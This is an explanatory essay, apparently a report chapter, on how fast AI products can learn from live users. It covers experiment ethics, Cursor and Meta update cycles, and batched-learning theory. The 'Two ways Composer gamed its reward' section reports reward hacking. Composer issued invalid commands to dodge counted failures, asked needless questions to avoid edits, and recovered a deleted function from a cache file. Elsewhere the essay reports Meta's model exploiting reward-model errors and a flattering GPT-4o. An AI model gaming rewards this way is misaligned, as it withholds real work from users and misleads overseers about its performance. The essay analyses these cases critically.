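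### Why a product can't try everything on its customers

A developer learns from its logs only about things its model does. Suppose ChatGPT gets 25,000 requests a day for help with one kind of negotiation and suggests an ultimatum in one case out of 10,000. Collecting 1,000 examples would take more than a year, compared with four days if it suggested an ultimatum in one case out of 100.

In both cases, however, 1,000 people get the advice. If one in fifty of them loses a job offer because of an ultimatum, 20 people are harmed so that the model can learn. A larger user base makes the experiment faster but no less harmful. The developer could stop early if it saw the damage, but it may never find out about the withdrawn offers.

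Anthropic says that when the stakes are high on legal, medical, parenting and financial questions, Claude acknowledges its limits and recommends human guidance. This caution is sensible, but it also means Anthropic will learn little from those conversations about how fuller advice would have turned out.

Facebook ran an experiment of this kind on 689,003 people for a week in January 2012. Adam Kramer of Facebook, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, wanted to know whether emotions spread between friends online. Facebook's main page, the News Feed, hid some friends' posts containing positive words from one group of people and some containing negative words from another. Each such post had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being hidden on any one viewing, though people could still find it on the friend's own page. For two control groups, Facebook hid a similar number of posts at random.

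When Facebook hid positive posts, people used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The main effects were about 0.02 standard deviations. Under the conventions used earlier for thumbs ratings, detecting an effect that small takes 16/0.02², or 40,000, people per group. Facebook had about 155,000 per group, far more than a psychology laboratory could recruit. But the experiment measured only people's words, so Facebook had to infer their feelings.

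The dispute began after the paper appeared in June 2014. Kramer and colleagues had written that users gave informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's data policy when they opened an account. Cornell University's review board had decided that its rules didn't apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics objected that participants had consented only to the standard terms and that no outside party had properly reviewed the ethics.

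The journal's editor partly agreed. Verma (2014), in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the American rules for research on human subjects, but was still concerned that it might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. Companies therefore have more legal freedom than universities to experiment on users, and public anger may restrain them more than the rules do.

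Researchers at the University of Zurich provoked a similar dispute in 2025, this time over persuasion. On Reddit's r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers used AI to comment on 1,061 posts without telling anyone. For each post, a model wrote 16 possible replies, another model picked the best and a researcher checked it for harmful content. *Can AI Change Your View?*, the team's draft report, gives these results.

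| Comments written by | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI given personal details inferred from the poster's history | 18% |
| AI given only the post | 17% |
| AI trained on earlier comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) bases these figures on 478 posts, excluding those that were later deleted. If none of the excluded posts would have produced a delta, the overall AI rate would fall from about 15 per cent to under 7. The human rate would presumably also fall under the same assumption, so the AI's advantage looks real. But people who post there have volunteered to hear counterarguments, so they are a poor guide to how uninterested or hostile people would respond.

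The 9 per cent result suggests that missing records aren't the whole problem. The forum records attempts at persuasion and their results, yet a model trained on the successful comments did worse than models without that training. The comparison isn't clean, because the trained model's comments came only from GPT-4o, while the others came from a mixture of three models. Still, copying what worked for other people may be a poor substitute for finding out how people respond to the model's own attempts.

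To get those responses, the researchers broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. Some of their accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the team told moderators the study would not have been feasible with disclosure, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The moderators replied that they often help researchers who ask first, but could not accept the manipulation of their members. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen.

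The university first said the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, though it formally warned the lead researcher. It later said its ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to obey the platform's rules. That advice wasn't binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. In its instructions to the AI that profiled posters, the team had also falsely stated that those people had given informed consent. Reddit threatened legal action. The researchers apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data, as Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports.

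A chatbot company can more easily justify comparing two sensible ways of explaining a mortgage, because its users know they are talking to an AI and either explanation might be better. It is much harder to justify giving some distressed people a response the company expects to be worse, or sending experimental arguments to a boss who doesn't know that an AI wrote them. Yet the company might learn things from those experiments that it couldn't learn from any amount of ordinary use.

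OpenAI tested its models' persuasiveness using a downloaded copy of r/changemyview. The forum's moderators compared this approach favourably with the Zurich experiment. Nobody on the forum was deceived, but the original posters never saw the models' arguments, so the test couldn't measure whether they would have changed their minds.

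## How quickly a model can be updated from live use

A developer whose traffic includes the right people may still learn slowly from them if each round of training and release takes a long time. Premise 5 is that learning needs few successive rounds, and the acceptable number depends on how long each round takes.

### The parts of a round

If every round has to wait for the results of the one before, then

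elapsed time ≥ number of dependent rounds × (interaction time + outcome delay + update time)

Interaction time is the latency of one interaction, and update time covers training, checks and release.

The formula gives a minimum because it leaves out the wait in each round while the developer collects enough interactions to train on (a *batch*). Having more users shortens that wait but not the three terms in the brackets.

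Suppose each round of updating needs 10,000 ten-minute conversations, users report a day later whether the advice worked, and the update takes five hours. A product with 1,000 such conversations a day needs about eleven days per round, mostly to collect the conversations. With a million a day, collecting them takes 14 minutes and the round takes a little over 29 hours. Having ten times as many users would then shorten the round by 13 minutes.

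### Learning from accepted and rejected code

The company behind the code editor Cursor has described two systems with unusually short rounds. The older one, Tab, guesses a programmer's next change whenever they type a character or move the cursor, and displays the guess if it seems good enough. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trained Tab on these decisions. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only when the programmer has at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion can then earn 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

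0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 0.25. The reward that Cursor actually uses also takes account of the suggestion's size and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

To raise the average reward J, training moves the weights in the direction

∇J = average of [r × ∇ log P(suggestion, given the code)]

where r is the reward for one suggestion and ∇ marks the direction that increases a quantity fastest. Accepted suggestions become more likely and rejected ones less likely. The formula works only with on-policy data, so Cursor releases a new version at every training step. Releasing it and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

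Waiting for an individual programmer to respond probably takes up only seconds of Cursor's update cycle. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce Cursor's method with open software, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer has not pressed Tab within ten seconds. If Cursor uses a similar rule, almost the whole cycle is spent collecting enough responses to fill a batch and releasing the updated model.

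How quickly a model can be updated depends heavily on traffic. Tab handles 25 to 33 million requests in one cycle, and a rival with a thousandth of the traffic would need nine to twelve weeks to handle as many. RLinf's team had too few users to train on, so it used another AI model to score the suggestions instead.

The new Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If programmers used to accept 25 suggestions in 100, they now accept about 25 in 79, and the number they reject falls from 75 to 54. Tab had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion. That skill is useful beyond programming too, but it is much narrower than learning to write better code.

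### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's second system, is an agent. A user describes a change in ordinary language, and Composer reads the files, runs commands and edits the code. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, reported that the company could release an improved version as often as every five hours. A round goes as follows:

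1. The editor records what users do in response to the current version's work.
2. Cursor gathers billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights according to those rewards.
4. Automated tests check that the new version has not become significantly worse. They include CursorBench, a set of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers.
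5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts collecting again.

Composer received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so most of the five hours went to collecting the batch, training, testing and releasing the updated model, rather than to waiting for people to respond.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests. Edits by the newly trained version stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. They also don't say how many rounds produced these gains, so it is unclear how much a single round adds.

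A company can release versions much faster than it can confirm that each one is better. Suppose one follow-up in ten is dissatisfied. By the formula used earlier for thumbs ratings, detecting a 3.13 per cent relative reduction in that rate takes about 147,000 messages per version. If the reduction came from twenty equal rounds, detecting the effect of one round would take 400 times as many, or about 59 million. Cursor's automated tests catch serious damage, and its A/B tests can measure the combined effect of many rounds.

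Noise is also why Jackson and colleagues need large batches to see any progress. Using older data would make this harder and increase the risk of overcorrecting a behaviour. For example, if users complain that explanations are too long, one update may fix the problem, and training again on the old complaints would make the explanations shorter than anyone had asked for. With a new version every five hours, nearly all the data can come from the model in training.

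Live use appears to be a finishing stage in Composer's training. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training an open model, Kimi K2.5, first on a large body of code and then by reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. The model's score on CursorBench rose from 36.0 to 61.3. That gain can't be compared directly with a 2 or 3 per cent change in users' behaviour, but most of Composer's programming ability evidently came from training without users.

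### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Cursor's Composer works by issuing commands in a set format. Cursor at first discarded any example containing an invalid command. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with invalid commands and treating them as negative examples.

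The other trick was harder to recognise. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by making none. It began to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking another question worse than attempting the work, and the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised.

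Tab's reward is also zero when it makes no suggestion. This works well for Tab because a programmer loses very little when a suggestion is missing. The same incentive causes problems for an agent that has been given a job, because an agent that keeps asking questions wastes its user's time.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more opportunities to cheat but also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users need working code and are less forgiving, so each trick in effect becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

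That last condition fails in reward hacking, and neither trick supports the argument very strongly. Composer learned both tricks with users present, and Cursor noticed the drop in editing because it was tracking how often the model edited code. Monitoring has also worked in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. The model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and Cursor's monitoring tools caught it without any users.

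Still, users can help expose a model's tricks. A programmer who asked for a change and got a question instead knows that the work isn't done, and Cursor can see that the file is unchanged. This protection is weaker for a chatbot that gives advice. Kongsilp's simulated customers thanked the assistant for refunds it had never issued, and real users preferred the flattering GPT-4o. Users can expose a trick only if they can see that something went wrong and the developer then looks at the right record.

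### Tasks that last for hours

Coding agents have so far worked for minutes at a time. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that, in tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Composer 2.5 averaged 6.7 minutes per task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged 8.8 or 17.7 minutes with Claude Opus 4.8, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer jobs in the background, with users returning every few hours or less often.

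Longer jobs would lengthen the loop. If a job takes eight hours and the rest of the round takes four, Cursor gets two rounds a day instead of nearly five. Users would also give fewer verdicts. Someone who judges one eight-hour job a day supplies an eighth as many as someone who judges eight one-hour jobs, so the batch takes eight times as long to fill. Adding users, or having each user run several agents, can make up for the missing verdicts but can't shorten the job.

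Cursor could keep releasing every five hours by overlapping the rounds. But by the time a user judged an eight-hour job, the company would already have replaced the version that started it. In its simulated training, the Cursor Research Team reduces this problem by loading new weights partway through a task, so at least the later steps come from a more recent version. Overlapping rounds doesn't help when the next change depends on how the current job turns out.

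Jackson and colleagues point out that feedback on a finished job should be clearer than a reaction to a single edit. However, it is harder to trace to a cause. According to Cursor, one attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a single mistaken command among hundreds barely affects the final reward.

For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore inserted a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. It then trained the model to behave without the hint as it would with it. This is close to what Kleine Buening and colleagues did with users' follow-up messages. The method works well when something marks the mistake, as an error message does in programming. A negotiator who concedes too early gets no such signal and may not discover the mistake until the deal is signed, if at all.

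### Meta's monthly rounds

Conversational products have moved more slowly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025, roughly one a month, while Cursor could fit more than 140 five-hour rounds into a month.

Meta's team got some feedback from users within minutes, for example by recording whether they continued the conversation within ten minutes. But Nie and colleagues found such signals noisy even after heavy filtering, so they relied mainly on trained annotators who compared replies. They used predictions of whether users would continue or give a thumbs-up only to help select training examples. They then compared each new version with the current one in a seven-day A/B test on a random group of users, typically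 10 per cent of traffic.

Seven of the eight versions increased both measures of engagement, which were roughly how many people used the characters and how much those people used them. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent on the first measure and 19.4 per cent on the second. Engagement is a doubtful measure of conversational skill, for the reasons given under premise 3, and some of the improvement came from letting the characters send pictures.

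The twelfth version shows why Meta didn't take bigger steps. A reward model trained on user traffic scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7 per cent of comparisons, well above the usual 50 to 65 per cent. With a reward model trained on internal conversations, the figure was only 43.7 per cent. When Meta released this version, use per active user fell by 2.9 per cent. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and afterwards tried to keep such win rates below 65 per cent. A limit like this makes each round safer but smaller, so the same total improvement takes more rounds.

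Fresh data mattered here too. Training the same starting model on prompts from the latest version's traffic, rather than older versions' traffic, led to 10.6 per cent more use per active user.

Annotators' judgements also went out of date quickly. A reward model trained on comparisons up to late September 2024 predicted that batch with 72.5 per cent accuracy, but the mid-October batch with only 57.2 per cent accuracy. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. After the team added the October comparisons to the training data, accuracy on them rose to 72.1 per cent. Meta therefore had to keep collecting new human judgements.

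A model can learn more easily from programming because users keep or delete its code inside the product as part of their own work. A user's reply to a chatbot arrives just as fast but contains less information about quality. Meta made up for this with annotators and week-long tests, which both take time, and having more users would not shorten either.

### Faster updates in research

The computation itself can be much quicker. In *Online Learning for LLMs*, Derehag (2026) had a small model answer a question and then immediately update about a million extra weights (an *adapter*). Answering and updating together took about 13 seconds for a 64-token answer. The server saved time by storing the intermediate results it computed while writing the answer and reusing them in training, though this raised its peak memory use during answering from 3 to 16 gibibytes. If feedback arrives after those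 results have been discarded, the server may have to recompute them.

Derehag measured the resources an update takes but did not test whether it taught the model anything useful. Faster updates also do little about noise. An adapter can learn one user's preferences from a few corrections, but an update meant for everyone needs a large batch of feedback, and collecting it still means waiting for people. Sending out the update is unlikely to be the obstacle, because the changes from one training step of Composer 2, a model with about a trillion weights, compress to a few gigabytes.

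Several research systems from 2026 carry out the full process from interaction to updated model, mostly without live users. *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) updates the model's weights from a day's interactions while the user is idle. In a four-day test with one synthetic user, its gains lasted from one day to the next.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) trained a model on existing logs, deployed it to a simulated user, and then trained it on the new feedback, which improved it further. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes repeating such a loop indefinitely, on the theory that a better model produces more informative experience. Together, the papers make a fair case that repeated updates can work technically. They are less informative about speed, since a simulated user can answer as fast as the computer runs.

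### What the large laboratories have disclosed

The large laboratories release models often but have said little about how much each new model learned from users. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to ChatGPT's "Instant" models on 10 February, 3 March, 16 March and 28 May 2026. OpenAI says the 3 March update directly reflected user feedback on tone, relevance and conversational flow. The 16 March update reduced teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe". It may have been a response to complaints about the previous version, in which case OpenAI gathered feedback and fixed a simple matter of style in about two weeks. OpenAI doesn't say in the notes whether it trained on users' reactions or had staff read them and decide what to fix.

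More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster learning. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol only a week later (Last Week in AI, *5 new models, 9 misalignment incidents, some Dots*, 2026), so it had probably begun work on the second model before the public used the first.

xAI has made bolder statements. In July 2025, after its chatbot Grok had posted antisemitic remarks, the company said that its millions of users let it quickly identify where training could be improved and update the model, as CBS News reported. In February 2026 Elon Musk promised weekly improvements to Grok 4.2 based on use and feedback, according to Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026). A weekly cycle is plausible, given what Cursor has done, but these are a company's descriptions of its own product, without measurements of what Grok learned.

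By late 2026, no large laboratory appeared to have disclosed a general-purpose chatbot whose weights change continuously as people use it. In January of that year, Transformer quoted Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicting that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" before the year ended. Products that remember their users usually store notes in a separate database and look them up later, so the model itself doesn't change, although it can appear to.

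Laboratories have good reasons to update models slowly. A model that learns new material can lose old abilities, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*, and hostile users could teach it to behave badly. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, whom Transformer also quotes, warns that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. A developer can rerun automated tests after every update, as Cursor does, but experts can't spend days talking to a version that the developer will replace within hours.

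Some faults also take people time to notice. OpenAI took about three days to recognise the problem with its flattering version of GPT-4o. With a new version every five hours, it would have released about fourteen more in that time. If users' ratings were part of the reward, each version would have learned from people who enjoyed the flattery.

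## How many successive rounds learning requires

A developer with a five-hour update cycle can fit about 1,750 rounds into a year, while one that waits a year for each result gets a single round. Premise 5 is that few rounds are enough. Mathematicians have studied the minimum number of rounds a learner needs when it can run a huge number of trials at once, and that minimum is very different for picking from a list than for carrying out a long plan.

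### Choosing among fixed options

Suppose an AI tutor can greet a discouraged pupil with any of ten opening lines, and its developer wants the one that most often gets the pupil to attempt a problem. This is a *multi-armed bandit* problem. Each option has an unknown average payoff, and the developer can learn about an option only by using it.

Testing has a cost, because a pupil who gets a poor line could have had the best one. *Regret* is the total of these costs. If μ* is the best line's success rate and μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the success rates of the lines that successive pupils receive, then the regret after T pupils is

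Regret = Tμ* − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_T)

If the best line works on 60 per cent of pupils and another on 50 per cent, giving the worse line to 1,000 pupils adds 100 to the regret.

A learner with unlimited rounds can see how each pupil responds before it picks the next pupil's line. With batches, it must decide what a whole group will get before it sees any of that group's results. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, worked out what this costs when there are two options. They had clinical trials in mind, where doctors might run a pilot and a full trial before giving the winning treatment to everyone. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the analysis to any number of options. Their method, *batched successive elimination*, works like this:

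1. In the first batch, the learner uses every option equally often.
2. It then drops any option whose average trails the leader's by at least √(γ log(TK)/τ). Here K is the number of options, τ is how many times the learner has used each surviving option, and γ sets how cautious it is.
3. It repeats this with the survivors in further batches.
4. In the last batch, it uses only the option with the highest average.

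The gap in step 2 shrinks as τ grows. A small first batch is enough to eliminate terrible options, and only those that are hard to tell apart continue into the larger batches.

With M batches, the worst-case regret grows in proportion to

T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

if we leave out logarithmic factors and the effect of the number of options. The exponent is easiest to understand with two batches. If the first contains n pupils, testing on them costs regret of up to about n. The test can detect differences of about 1/√n, so the learner may choose a line that is worse by that amount and use it on nearly everyone else, which costs about T/√n. These costs are equal when n is T^(2/3), and the regret is then of the same order.

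For a billion pupils, the formula gives:

| Batches | Regret, leaving out other factors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000,000 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 139,000 |
| 4 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 44,000 |
| One per pupil | 32,000 |

With one batch, the learner can never use what it finds out. A second batch removes 99.9 per cent of the regret, and with five batches the regret is only 40 per cent higher than with a billion batches. Only four of the five batches are tests, since the last one uses the winner. With three batches, the learner would test all the lines on about 139,000 pupils, keep testing those not yet ruled out until it had reached 52 million pupils in total, and give the winner to the remaining 948 million.

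Gao and colleagues prove that no method can do much better with the same number of batches, even one that chooses each batch's size after seeing the earlier results. The number of batches needed to come close to full adaptivity grows very slowly, as log log T, where T is the number of pupils. Squaring T adds about one batch. In a simulation of 50,000 uses, with one option that succeeded 60 per cent of the time and two that succeeded 50 per cent, four batches did nearly as well as a standard method that updates after every use.

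These results are for the hardest cases, where the options are close enough to be confusing but far enough apart to matter. When the differences are large, a fully adaptive learner does much better than the table suggests, and a batched learner needs more rounds to match it. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2020) gives a method that performs about as well as the fully adaptive learner, using a number of rounds proportional to log T. For a billion uses, that is roughly twenty rounds instead of five, up to a constant factor. At Cursor's pace, twenty rounds would still take less than a week.

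### When the best option varies

The better of two options can depend on the person, as when a line that encourages a nine-year-old annoys an adult. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (Jiang and Ma, 2025) studies such choices when the learner doesn't know in advance how many people are nearly indifferent between the options. With a small, fixed number of batches, not knowing this carries a penalty that grows as a power of T, the number of people served. The penalty shrinks as batches are added and vanishes once their number reaches the order of log log T, but it shrinks more slowly when more personal characteristics matter. In a simple case of the result, each extra batch eventually reduces the penalty's exponent by about a third if one characteristic matters, but only by about a twelfth if ten do.

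Learning personalised openings may therefore take several times as many rounds as learning a universal one. The extra rounds may not matter much for political persuasion, where Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model about the listener hardly helped, but they could matter more for tutoring.

Changing tastes are a worse problem. A joke that works the first time may be tiresome by the twentieth. Esfandiari and colleagues consider an extreme version, in which payoffs can follow any sequence and regret is measured against the best single option in hindsight. A batched learner then needs at least on the order of √(T/K) rounds to match a fully adaptive one. With a billion uses and ten options, that is 10,000 rounds, or nearly six years at five hours each.

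The figure of 10,000 is surely far too pessimistic, because real pupils are not trying to defeat the tutor. But the result gives some support to Reed's remark that each release may change what people want.

### Skills with many dependent stages

Managing, negotiating and long-term advising involve a series of decisions, each of which affects later situations. The usual model has H stages. At each one, the learner observes a situation, takes an action and moves to a new situation. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and a *trajectory* is one complete run through the stages.

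In health care, education or dialogue, deploying a new policy can be slow and risky, even if collecting data with an existing one is easy. In *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed judging algorithms by how many different policies they have to try before finding a good one. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) defined this measure formally in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. An algorithm has a *deployment complexity* of K if, after K deployments with at most N trajectories each, it very probably returns a policy whose expected reward is within a chosen margin of the best possible. The algorithm has to fix N in advance, and N can be large but can't grow exponentially with the number of stages.

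Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case, even an algorithm free to deploy any policy it likes needs a number of deployments on the order of

H / ⌈log_d(NH)⌉

where d is the number of dimensions used to describe a situation and action, and the brackets mean rounding up. Take 10 dimensions and 100 stages. With a million trajectories per deployment, NH is 10⁸, its logarithm to base 10 is 8, and the expression equals 12.5. With a billion trajectories, the logarithm is 11 and the expression equals about 9.1. A thousand times as many users have saved about a quarter of the rounds. Halving the original 12.5 would take 10¹⁴ trajectories per deployment, a hundred million times as many as before.

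The result holds only up to a constant factor, so the real minimum could be several times larger or smaller. The numbers are better as evidence of how little adding users helps than as an estimate of how many rounds a skill needs.

A combination lock with 100 dials of ten digits each illustrates why adding users helps so little. The dials must be set in order, and the lock jams at the first wrong digit. Someone who can try again after each failure finds each digit within ten attempts and opens the lock in at most 1,000. If a million people must all choose their codes before anyone starts, they can cover every combination of the first six digits. One of them gets past the sixth dial, but the group learns almost nothing about the dials beyond it. The next million people can start with those six digits and find six more, so the lock takes 17 rounds. Groups of a billion would find nine digits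 at a time and need 12 rounds, and opening the lock in one round would take 10¹⁰⁰ people.

The problems Huang and colleagues analyse are more complicated than a lock, so the numbers differ a little, but the difficulty is the same. A learner that hasn't yet found a good way through the early stages can't get enough people to the later ones to find out what works there. Each deployment extends what it knows by only about log_d(NH) stages. Their example is a medical treatment given in several stages. If the first stage doesn't help, patients may refuse to continue, leaving too few for the doctors to work out the second. Likewise, a negotiating agent that offends people with its opening offer will learn little about closing a deal.

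A large user base still helps because a developer can try different strategies on different users at the same time. If every user in a deployment had to get the same action in the same situation, learning would take on the order of dH deployments in the worst case, or about 1,000 in this example. Huang and colleagues describe an algorithm that mixes strategies and explores one stage at a time. It needs only H deployments, or 100, provided that some strategy can reach each kind of situation often enough. Most of the benefit comes from having enough users to try many strategies at once, and adding more users beyond that reduces the number of deployments much less.

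Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, combine this kind of result with the one for bandits. For T trajectories and A possible actions at each stage, keeping regret low takes at least on the order of

H/log_A(T) + log log T

batches, and H + log log T are enough. The second term is the familiar cost of choosing among fixed options. With a single stage it dominates, and with a hundred stages it hardly matters.

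### Assumptions that remove the limit

Huang and colleagues point out that fewer deployments can be enough if trajectories start in situations spread over the whole problem, or if every situation is reachable within the first few steps. One deployment can be enough if the learner has exponentially many trajectories, but no product will ever have the 10¹⁰⁰ users this could require.

Starting in the middle is more promising, because people come to a chatbot at different stages of a project. One is planning a business, another has just lost a co-founder and a third is running out of money, so the developer can study early and late stages at once. But these people reached their situations through decisions that the model didn't make. If excellent guidance would produce situations that are rare today, such as a team that has trusted its manager through nine difficult months, few users will be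 in those situations when they come to the chatbot.

A developer could also look for later stages in its archives, but learning from them might require an impractical amount of data. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that when a learner can't choose how its data is collected, the number of recorded steps it needs in the worst case grows in proportion to A^H, where A is the number of possible actions at each stage and H is the number of stages, unless there are few distinct situations. With ten possible actions at each of 12 stages, A^H is a trillion, and a thirteenth stage would multiply it by ten. ChatGPT would need 400 days to receive a trillion messages, even if every message concerned the same problem.

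Learning can take far fewer rounds in practice than in the worst case. Matsushima and colleagues taught simulated robots to move in five to ten deployments, compared with hundreds to millions for standard methods. In each deployment, the robot collected 100,000 or 200,000 steps of experience. Their algorithm used this data to build a model of how the robot moved, then trained the robot in that model while keeping its behaviour close to what it had already tried.

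This worked partly because the physics of a robot's legs is the same at every step, so lessons from one stride apply to the next. With the combination lock, knowing six digits doesn't help to find the seventh. Working with people is presumably somewhere in between. A manager who has learned to deliver bad news in March can probably do it in October, but may not be able to predict how the March news will affect the October meeting.

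### Larger batches and training steps

These proofs cover algorithms other than large language models, which are trained by changing their weights in many small steps. Each step follows an estimate of the *gradient*, the direction of fastest improvement, and an estimate from too few examples is mostly noise.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, found that the number of steps S needed to reach a given level of performance roughly follows

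S = S_min(1 + B_crit/B)

where B is the number of examples in a batch, S_min is the number of steps required with enormous batches, and B_crit is the *critical batch size*. If B is a tenth of B_crit, training takes 11 times the minimum number of steps. At B_crit it takes twice the minimum, at ten times B_crit 1.1 times, and at a hundred times B_crit 1.01 times. Two very large batches point in nearly the same direction, so combining them barely improves the estimate.

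In the 2018 measurements, the largest useful batches ranged from tens of thousands of examples, for recognising images, to millions, for agents playing the video game Dota 2. McCandlish and colleagues expected the largest useful batch size to be higher when results are partly random and hard to trace to particular actions. Both are true of most feedback from users, so a company with a lot of traffic can probably use very large batches.

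They also proposed a shortcut for estimating the threshold, which is to divide the variation among individual examples' gradients by the squared size of the average gradient. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on the shortcut but not on the threshold. The researchers resumed training two language models from various saved points, using different batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did no harm. The shortcut's estimates were too low by several orders of magnitude. The measured threshold was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. Increasing the batch size during training gave a slightly better result with 43 per cent fewer steps.

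The threshold was similar for a model with seven times as many parameters. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also finds that the relation between batch size and steps hardly depends on model size, though it does depend on the amount of data. Developers already increase batch sizes during training. According to *LIBRA* (2026), the batches used to train the language model MiniMax-01 grew from 16 million to 128 million tokens.

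Those language models were all learning to predict text. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in reinforcement learning, which is closer to learning from users. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem, until it reached roughly 77 per cent accuracy on competition questions.

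| Problems per update | Updates needed | Answers used |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 120 | 123,000 |
| 256 | 60 | 123,000 |
| 512 | 30 | 123,000 |
| 1,024 | 15 | 123,000 |
| 2,048 | 12 | 197,000 |
| 4,096 | 6 | 197,000 |

Doubling the batch halved the number of updates without requiring more data, for batches of up to 1,024 problems. This required larger adjustments to the weights as the batch grew. When the researchers doubled the batch from 128 to 256 but kept the adjustments the same size, the model needed 100 updates instead of 60.

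Beyond 1,024 problems per update, the model needed 60 per cent more answers. Li and colleagues had to generate every answer on their hardware, so training took 14 hours or more instead of 8.4. A developer with more traffic than it can use might still prefer fewer, larger updates. If each update took five hours, as with Composer, going from 15 updates to six would save nearly two days, and the extra answers would require no additional effort from users. The counts are approximate because the team tested the model only at intervals.

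A developer can also make several updates from one collection of data. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced new answers to train on. The first row below gives the model's results on a mathematics test, and the second shows how often an AI judge preferred its answers in comparisons on general instructions.

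| Test | Before training | One fixed set of answers | Periodic new answers | New answers at every update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 47.4% | 53.7% | 58.9% | 58.7% |
| Instructions | 27.3% | 53.2% | 81.6% | 83.1% |

One fixed set of answers produced about half of the possible gain. Periodic new answers, added every hundred updates for mathematics and every ten for instructions, produced nearly all of it. This is perhaps the best evidence for premise 5, because the model had already learned a great deal before the experiment, as a deployed chatbot has. The model seems to need several rounds, but far fewer than one per update. However, software scored all the answers, and the model did not interact with people, whose reactions might change as it improved.

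Some commercial systems make the same compromise. *CoRe* (2026) describes a large video search service that retrains every week to follow its users' interests. The service makes many updates from each set of preferences because training only on fresh answers would take more than a week.

### A worked example: choosing an opening line

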